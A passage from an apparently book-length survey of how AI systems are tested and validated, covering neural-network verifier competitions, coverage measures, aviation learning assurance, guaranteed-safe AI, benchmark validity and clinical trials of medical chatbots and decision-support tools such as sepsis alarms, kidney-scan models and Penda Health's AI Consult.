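A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions in the competition, which looks suspiciously good for a tool that placed tenth overall and gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks. No other tool refuted the result, but the benchmark's makers had removed most images for which a standard search could find a counterexample, so a false proof was unlikely to be exposed.

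### Does test coverage find faults?

When testers can't prove that a system meets its specification, they run test cases instead and need some idea of when they have run enough. In conventional software, they often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, aviation rules require tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

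Code coverage means little for a neural network, since a single input runs nearly every line. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Their tool, DeepXplore, found thousands of errors by searching for inputs that raised this share and led similar networks to give different outputs.

It was less clear that coverage explained the earlier successes. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues reported no strong correlation, on natural inputs, between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it revealed. They suspected that the successes came from the adversarial search used alongside the coverage measure. When Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to increase neuron coverage a year later, the tests found fewer defects and the images looked less natural.

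Neuron coverage can be a weak measure. In the two-unit network, a single test at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2 activates both units, so coverage is 100% even though the tester knows y at only one point. Researchers have since proposed finer measures, some of which compare a network's internal activity on a test with its activity on the training data. These may help testers choose which cases to examine next, but they are an unreliable basis for deciding that testing is finished.

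Coverage of situations is more useful. Testers of a driving system might list four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and six kinds of road user, then check that they have cases for all 120 combinations. A person can understand and fix a missing combination, such as a wheelchair user in fog at dusk. However, the list covers only the factors that somebody thought to include.

### Learning assurance in aviation

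Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do that with a trained network, because no requirement corresponds to any particular weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that breaking requirements down in the usual way may not fully describe such a system's behaviour. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which extends the requirements to the data and the training process.

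Developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate and use them to set requirements for the data. They collect and label the data, and check that it is accurate, complete and representative of those conditions. Next they train the model, record how they trained it, and verify its performance and robustness on data they held back. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. Finally, they recheck the data and confirm that every requirement has been met. Engineers draw this process as a W, with one dip for training the model and another for implementing it.

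The process catches errors that a proof about the finished network would miss, such as a training set with no night landings. It gives weaker evidence than a proof does of how the network will behave, because a careful team can follow every step and still produce a network that fails in an unexpected situation. EASA also asks for monitoring after release.

Much of this was still a proposal in September 2026. EASA published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a proposed new version of its technical guidance in June 2026. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the draft specifications cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal would apply the framework to each branch of aviation.

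### "Verified, therefore safe"

It is tempting to treat a verified system as a safe one. That inference needs four premises:

1. The verifier's answer is correct.
2. The network in the product behaves like the one the verifier analysed.
3. Every input the product meets lies in the region that the proof covers.
4. The specification captures what matters.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. This is probably the easiest weakness to fix, because a verifier can write out its proof for a simpler, separate program to check. The organisers hope to require this eventually. EASA takes a similar view of tools in general, which may not need official qualification if somebody fully and independently checks their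 output.

The product can differ from the analysed network because of rounding. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but real chips round at every step, and different chips and software libraries round differently. Ladner and colleagues now run each supposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. They concede that the verdict can still depend on rounding for inputs very close to a property's boundary. Leaving a safety margin in the specification solves most of this problem.

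A proof often covers only a tiny range of inputs. In the vision-transformer benchmark, a proof shows that the network gives the same answer for one photo and every image that differs from it by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. It doesn't cover a photo taken a step to the left, or other photos in general. The two networks in that benchmark classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

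The fourth premise is the weakest, and better verifiers will not fix it. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write "a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. So they verify a property they can write down, such as stability under small changes in brightness, and hope that it is close enough to recognising pedestrians correctly.

The sentence filters in the competition are an example of this for language. They are small networks meant to screen messages for a larger chatbot, some of them for medical queries. The designers took each sentence that a filter should recognise, generated variants with the same meaning, and converted them all into lists of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around those points and required the filter to give the right answer everywhere inside it. But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a patient may phrase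 the question in a way that falls outside it. Even a perfect score would concern only which messages the filter recognises. The specification doesn't cover whether the chatbot gives good medical advice, because nobody knows how to specify that.

Specifications can be wrong even when the inputs are simple. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties required that "carry on" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks. Further examination showed that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was wrong. The failed proof exposed this error, but if a necessary property is missing from the list, every proof can succeed without revealing the omission.

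This seems to have happened with ACAS Xu. Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a long series of them and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the advice and the motion together. They started from every situation in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards second by second to see whether a flight could get there from a safe distance. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. Proofs about single pieces of advice had not made these networks safe, but the networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show whether the later system is safe.

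### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

Some researchers propose writing the specification in terms of the system's effects on the world instead of the network's outputs. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out a programme they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

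Bak and Tran's study is a small example, although they did not present it as one. Their equations of flight are the world model, and "never within 500 feet at the same altitude" is the specification. This specification is far easier to write than a list of correct turns, and far closer to what people care about. When they restricted the drone's speed, they could also prove that a version of the system that rounds its inputs avoids collisions.

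Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argued in 2024 that nobody can obtain strong guarantees about the physical world this way. A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate, and accurate models of people, bodies or cities would need more detail and more measurements than anyone has. On this view, the programme only replaces the gap between specification and need with a gap between the world model and the world. Bak and Tran's proof, for example, no longer holds if a pilot turns unexpectedly.

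Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It can allow the other aircraft any turn it is physically capable of, or treat every unidentified object on the road as a person. If sensors detect something that the model rules out, the system can hand over to a simple backup controller. This is a good reply where physics sets firm limits and a safe fallback exists. However, a car that treats every unidentified object as a person will keep stopping for harmless things such as plastic bags.

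Cameras add another difficulty, because a proof about a car and a pedestrian must connect the pedestrian to the pixels. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for a network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and verifiers analyse the two networks together. Several verifiers solved all 60 questions. The proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate, so they do not cover a suitcase on the taxiway unless those images can include one.

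Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work, and the evidence supports this. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months, using an AI coding tool to write the program. It solved 3,108 questions with no wrong answers on record. Proofs are likely to take much less work to produce. Deciding what to prove is a different kind of work, and easier proofs help with it only indirectly, by letting people try a specification and see what it permits.

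Verification against a specification looks promising for an aircraft or a power grid. Verifying a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain would require a world model that predicts whether a frightened person will call an ambulance after reading a particular reply. No such model exists, and the only way to build one would be to study how people respond to such replies.

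## Validation for the real use

To find out whether frightened people will act on a chatbot's advice about chest pain, a developer has to study people, which is slow. Most developers start with a quicker measure, such as the chatbot's score on a set of medical questions. The score's construct validity and external validity determine what anyone can conclude from it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, places and times outside the test.

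A test can have construct validity without external validity, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital checks a sepsis alarm against billing codes, and its clerks enter the code for sepsis only when a doctor has treated the patient for it. The test then measures how well the alarm agrees with the doctors, including when they are wrong. Its construct validity is poor, and testing every patient the hospital admits would not improve it. Suppose instead that specialists review each record to decide who had sepsis, but all the patients are under 50. The test now measures how well the alarm detects sepsis, but the result may not hold for 80-year-olds.

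### From a score to a claim

Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, and its developer concludes that people with chest pain can rely on it. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

| Assumption | How it could fail for chest pain |
|---|---|
| The items represent the task | Exam questions list the relevant symptoms in medical language, but a patient types "my chest feels funny" |
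| The scoring tracks what matters | Marks go to naming the disease, but the patient needs to know whether to call an ambulance |
| Users behave as assumed | The patient doesn't mention the pain in their arm, or reads good advice and stays at home |
| The setting is alike | The questions come from US exams, but the patient lives in a country with a different emergency number |

The first two rows are mainly about construct validity and the last two about external validity. The boundary between them depends on what the developer claims. Patients who leave things out are a problem for external validity if the developer claims only that the chatbot knows medicine. But if the developer claims that it can advise patients, a test without patients measures the wrong thing, which is a problem for construct validity.

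Published benchmarks often give little support for even the first two assumptions. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from whatever data were easy to get, which can distort scores in ways that are hard to see. For example, people who write no-calculator exams choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

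Definitions and scoring also had problems. Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks on a medical question because of its punctuation. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

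A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it is, so these figures are better evidence of what designers report than of how many benchmarks are invalid. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On 46 papers that two of them read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, buyers shouldn't assume that someone has checked what a benchmark score measures.

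### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had already seen both kinds of failure in a sepsis model from Epic, whose software stores patient records for much of the US hospital system. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and its documentation listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, which tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

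The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. In most of the cases it caught, doctors were treating the patient promptly anyway. Only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, had both an alert and late antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert could have helped.

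Michigan's patients may have differed from those at the three original health systems, which would be a failure of external validity. But part of the problem seems to be what the score measured. In 2024 another Michigan team reported that the predictions the model made before a doctor ordered a blood culture ranked patients barely better than chance. Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection, so the model was apparently relying on signs of their suspicion. A hospital could therefore have confirmed Epic's figures on its own records and still bought an alarm that flagged patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Epic has since revised the model.

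### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

A sepsis alarm produces a number, which testers can at least compare with a diagnosis. A chatbot's answer depends on what someone types, and its effect depends on what that person does next. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested the whole sequence with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

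Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

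The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group, who used a search engine, chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a chatbot. They named conditions correctly in a little under half of cases, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

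Part of the loss came from what participants told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two people sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and it advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

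The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned in conversation | Right level of care, model alone |
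|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions and the worst at choosing the level of care. A hospital that picked its chatbot by how well it named conditions would have picked the one most likely to recommend the wrong level of care. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions and the best at choosing the level of care, though the margins of error for level of care overlap.

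Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, a popular way to test chatbots without recruiting anyone. These simulated patients did better than people, with 60.7% naming a relevant condition and 57.3% choosing the right level of care. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a scenario did not predict how well real people did on the same task.

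The trial has limits. Nobody in it was ill, and a person with real pain may describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. The scoring also favoured long lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition on it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The fall from 95% to 34% therefore probably overstates the loss in accuracy. The level of care is the better measure because it decides whether someone gets to hospital, and accuracy on it fell by about 12 points. This smaller fall is not reassuring, because the models alone were already wrong in 44% of cases.

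### Splitting the gap

If a developer knew what caused the 61-point drop from 95% to 34%, it would know which kind of test to improve. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial's data in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, dropping the benchmark's assumptions one at a time.

| What the model receives and who answers | Relevant condition named | Drop |
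|---|---|---|
| The doctors' full scenario; the model answers | 95% | |
| A single message that a participant wrote; the model answers | 83% | 12 points |
| A conversation over several turns; the model answers | 64% | 19 points |
| A conversation over several turns; the participant answers | 34% | 30 points |

The transcripts suggest some reasons why conversation made things worse, even though more turns give a model more chances to learn about the symptoms. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to raise anything else. In two of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details.

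Raman and colleagues call the first two steps failures of task assumptions, the assumptions that the benchmark's conversations resemble real ones. Anyone with a sample of real conversations can test these assumptions. The last step is a failure of an outcome assumption, an assumption about what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the patient follows the advice or whether a better diagnosis leads to better health. Testing that requires data on what people did or what happened to them.

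This is why better benchmarks can explain only about half of the 61-point gap. If designers replaced the doctors' scenarios with patients' own messages and scored whole conversations, the model's score would fall 31 points, from 95% to 64%. That score would be more accurate, but patients would be no better off. The other 30 points are lost after the model's last reply, which is where a benchmark stops measuring.

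The size of each share depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the model had lost only 5 points when it received the doctors' complete descriptions over several turns. Taking the conversation step first would then assign 5 points to conversation and 26 to the patients' wording, instead of 19 and 12. The total would still be 31, as Raman and colleagues point out, because both orders start and end with the same test conditions.

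That holds only while both steps come before the patient's decision. If participants had read the model's reply to a complete scenario before deciding, they might have lost more or fewer than 30 points, and the split between the halves would change. The trial had no such group. The middle figure is also uncertain. It is 64% in the reanalysis, but Bean and colleagues counted a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. With their average of about 69%, the split would be 26 points and 35.

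"About half" is therefore a rough figure from a single trial, and Raman and colleagues don't expect their numbers to generalise. The finding more likely to hold elsewhere is that any test that ends with the model's output misses some of the loss.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Developers could at least write these assumptions down. Raman and colleagues propose a BenchmarkCard, a short form that a benchmark's designers fill in once. They record who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the exchange has one turn or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. Someone considering a model then marks whether each answer holds for their own use.

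The card records that seven experienced doctors wrote and reviewed the ten scenarios, that the scenarios are complete, and that the model answers in one turn and makes the decision. A health service planning a public chatbot would mark nearly all of these as false for its chatbot, since patients write their own messages, leave out information, reply several times and decide for themselves. The exercise might take an hour, and the service would learn that a 95% score has little bearing on its plan.

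The staged evaluation starts with the card. The health service then collects some real conversations and measures how far performance falls on them. If the fall is large, it improves the model and tests it again. Next it ranks the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how little evidence exists for them, and tests the most important with behavioural studies or randomized trials. The cheaper tests come first so that the service can reject a bad chatbot before anybody pays for a trial.

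Raman and colleagues go too far when they write that practitioners "can safely deploy" once performance in evaluation and in deployment is about equal. Equal performance means only that the evaluation score is a good forecast of performance in deployment. If a benchmark correctly predicted that 44% of users would choose the right level of care, it would be an excellent benchmark, but nobody should release the chatbot. The health service still needs to set a pass mark for what users do as well as for what the model writes.

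Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards change what people deploy. The cards also depend on designers answering honestly, although most of the questions are factual enough that a false answer would be easy to spot.

### When the users approve

Tests with real users can also mislead if they measure the wrong outcome. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model that gave second opinions to community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The model was GPT-4, according to *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025).

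Twenty-one health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, read the model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and gave the actual treatment, so the model's advice could not hurt anyone. Afterwards the physician rated both plans without being told which was which.

Health workers using the model changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and they reported that it helped them give better care in 95% of encounters. Academic physicians read the notes for 59 of the patients and found errors in 63% of the original plans. That share fell by 16 percentage points after the model's comments.

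The physicians who had examined the patients judged that 64% of the original plans contained an error. The error rate for the revised plans was about one percentage point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed medications slightly less often but included useless tests slightly more often.

Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The model led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but more unnecessary tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. It did not help them find more people who were ill. About 11% of the patients tested for anaemia had it, and the health workers' plans missed roughly nine in ten of those cases before and after the model's comments.

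In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones. Keeping a person in charge of the decision, a common safeguard, therefore did little to separate good advice from bad.

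The disagreement between the two groups of physicians is hard to interpret. Much of it concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have known who was unlikely to keep taking the pills. The 59 cases were also a selected group, mostly ones where the on-site physician had seen serious harm or a big difference between the plans. But a developer who had asked only the users and a panel of experts reading notes would have had two favourable results and would not have known about the laboratory findings.

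### Do newer models close the gap?

The British trial's results may not apply to current models, because participants used the trial's models between August and October 2024 and developers have since released far stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better too.

The objection is stronger for choosing the level of care than for identifying conditions. The models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped there. Nearly all the loss was in communication. On the level of care, the models alone were wrong in 44% of cases, and a more capable model could fix much of that. It might also communicate better, for instance by asking how quickly a headache came on before recommending a dark room.

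*SymptomAI* (2026) describes a nationwide study in which people with real symptoms used an experimental agent, and reports that the agent performed strongly across many conditions and styles of communication. It also says that, as of May 2026, all the major consumer chatbots let the user lead the conversation and did not insist on more information about symptoms before suggesting diagnoses. If so, much newer products still had the weakness seen in 2024, though it was a design choice that developers could reverse.

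*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) introduces the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first, untidy account and the tidy case that most benchmarks start with. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing models on this stage by checking whether they ask the key questions first and whether they correct a patient's unsafe plan.

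Language models can greatly help people who already know what to report. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial in which 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The British trial therefore doesn't show that language models are no help in diagnosing illness, but helping medical students isn't enough reason to release a chatbot to the public.

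Another randomized study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that took people through fixed steps before a doctor's appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations about as safe as the chatbot's, but more comprehensive and better fitted to each patient. People who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

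The study is good evidence that structure improves a conversation, but weaker evidence that the appointment goes better, because participants answered the survey immediately after the chat, and the health workers in Kano were also pleased with their model. All three groups had an AI system, so the study can't show whether any of them did better than they would have with a search engine and a notepad.

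None of this replaces repeating the British trial with current models, which would not cost much. Participants' pay came to about £2,900, at £2.25 each, and data collection took less than eight weeks. A developer would need doctors to write new scenarios, since the old ones are now public and may be in training data.

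## Trials at the place of use

Nobody in the British chatbot trial was ill. To find out what a system does for ill people, testers have to test it in the ward or clinic where staff will use it. They can do this gradually. A hospital might test a new sepsis alarm in four steps, and it can drop the alarm after any of them.

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
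| Test on past data | Testers run the alarm on stored records | Whether it flags the right patients in those records | Whether it works on live data |
| Silent trial | The alarm scores current patients, but only researchers see the scores | Whether it works on this hospital's live data | What nurses would do with an alert |
| Small supervised pilot | A few nurses receive alerts while a senior clinician watches what follows | Whether nurses notice the alerts, trust them and have time for them | Whether patients do better, and whether the alarm causes rare harms |
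| Randomized trial | Chance decides which wards or patients get the alarm | Whether the alarm changes what happens to patients | Whether the result holds in other hospitals or for the next version |

### Reading past records closely

A test on past data can reveal much more than a score if an expert reads the cases. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on the records of patients in north-west England. The model had to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose a remedy. An experienced clinician then checked its work on 277 patients, chosen to cover both simple and complicated cases.

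The clinician found a problem in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model had flagged all of them. It also correctly cleared 59 of the other 71. But its output was fully correct, including the remedy, for only 130 of the 277 (47%).

The researchers identified 178 separate failures, of which 25 were factual errors, such as the claim that a brand of heart medicine contained an opioid. The other 153 were failures to apply knowledge in context. For example, the model recommended that a woman stop one of her two strengths of the blood-pressure drug ramipril as a duplicate. She needed both to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model also advised restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them all nine months earlier. Giving the model a drug database would not have prevented either mistake.

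The records contained only codes, without doctors' written notes, so the model sometimes lacked useful context. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clinician worked from the same codes. A bigger weakness is that the study relied on one clinician, who could see the model's answers while judging them. The clinician agreed with the model on whether there was a problem in 96% of cases. When the researchers ran the model again on the same patients, its answers varied enough that they would expect agreement of only about 88%. Normand and colleagues conclude that seeing the original answers had probably influenced the clinician. If so, a busy pharmacist might rely on the model even more than this clinician did, whose only job was to find its mistakes.

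### A silent trial of kidney scans

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions cannot see its outputs. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "shadow trial" as another name for it. Hiding the outputs protects patients from the system's mistakes and prevents its predictions from influencing the outcomes used to test them. If surgeons could see a model's prediction that a child will need surgery, they might operate because of it and make the prediction come true.

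*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model was meant to predict from an early ultrasound image whether an infant with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some children recover by themselves, so doctors scan them every few months for several years to find out which ones need surgery. They sometimes also order more invasive tests, which can involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer.

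The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth that they held back for testing. They then ran a silent trial from August to December 2020. Doctors treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions for 523 new scans. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model predicted surgery for every kidney.

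The team suspected three differences in the new data. The patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same cropping and adjustment. The researchers first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Blanking out either piece of information raised it slightly more, to 0.57 at best.

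The team then checked the image files and found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. JPEG compression discards some fine detail that a person would hardly notice, but the model had learned only from JPEGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 more, where it reached 0.91. A version that did not use age and side did just as well, at 0.92.

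A test on the original records probably could not have found this fault, because all of those images had the same format. In a live clinic, the first version would have pointed towards surgery for every child until somebody noticed.

The final model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery (a specificity of 54%). Kwong and colleagues also checked for bias and found a sensitivity above 90% in every group for which they could calculate it. The 100% sensitivity for girls is weak evidence, because it came from only six scans of obstructed kidneys.

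The team also used the trial to ask families what they wanted. Of 44 people who answered a questionnaire after a clinic visit, 34 said their top priority was knowing whether their child would need surgery, the outcome the model predicted. About two-thirds supported using AI in their care. Others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about AI.

Kwong and colleagues say that these concerns helped shape the interface, but they give no example of a feature that changed because of the questionnaire. The clearest use they describe is deciding what to explain to families, such as that they will still see a clinician. Patient representatives did help refine the interface, working with doctors, nurse practitioners and programmers to simplify the instructions and protect confidentiality. The program runs on the clinic's own computer, sends nothing over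 the internet, and gives an answer in less than a minute.

Few published silent trials pay this much attention to people. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues in February 2026, found 75 such trials in the literature from 2015 to 2025. The articles overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer compared outputs with the actual conditions of patients on site, and the articles included relatively little about engaging stakeholders or how staff would interact with the system. Some teams may have done this work without reporting it, in which case hospitals reading the articles can't learn from it.

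No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the kidney study, wants the trials to be mandatory. The guidelines should probably come first, because if hospitals had to run silent trials before anyone had settled what to measure, many would only calculate another AUROC.

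### When people act on the output

A silent trial misses the errors that arise when nurses ignore alerts or trust them too much, because the nurses never see the alerts. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, discovered this when it built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes for mistakes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, describes the tool's development.

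In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice. However, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct and useful advice.

Penda made the second version check the notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red one before continuing. This caused new problems:

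- Closing a red alert counted as an action that started another check, which could produce another red alert while the clinician was still typing.
- In an early design, advice came when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back.
- The tool raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real, but that clinicians could not fill without changing how they worked. Penda made the threshold more lenient.

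Penda found and fixed these problems by letting clinicians try the tool. None of them came from a lack of medical knowledge in the model. Finding and fixing such problems is the main reason to run a small pilot.

Over-reliance is harder to spot than an ignored alert, because a clinician who accepts bad advice looks the same as one who accepts good advice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development. It found signs of extra work for staff and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. But it found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from radiology and rich countries, so nobody knows how common these problems are. A hospital could measure over-reliance in simulated shifts by planting wrong alerts and counting how many nurses question them.

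Once the second version was running, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians who had the tool and clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In that group, the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Clinicians may have learned better medicine from the tool or learned what to write to avoid a red alert, and physicians who see only the notes would have trouble telling which. Patients' own reports gave weaker evidence of a benefit. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

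### What randomization adds

Keen clinicians and well-run clinics tend to adopt new tools first, and their patients might have done better even without the tool. A randomized trial assigns the tool by chance, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the tool.

AI Consult went through such a trial from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports that 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya. The researchers randomized the officers instead of the patients. This makes sense because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients assigned to care without the tool.

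The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to the medical news site ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, says the tool is safe and improved clinical decisions.

This result leaves open whether the tool helps patients. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points on the difference. The tool could therefore have cut treatment failures from 2.0% to about 1.5%, or raised them to nearly 3%, without the trial clearly showing either. The true margin is probably wider because outcomes for patients of the same officer are not independent.

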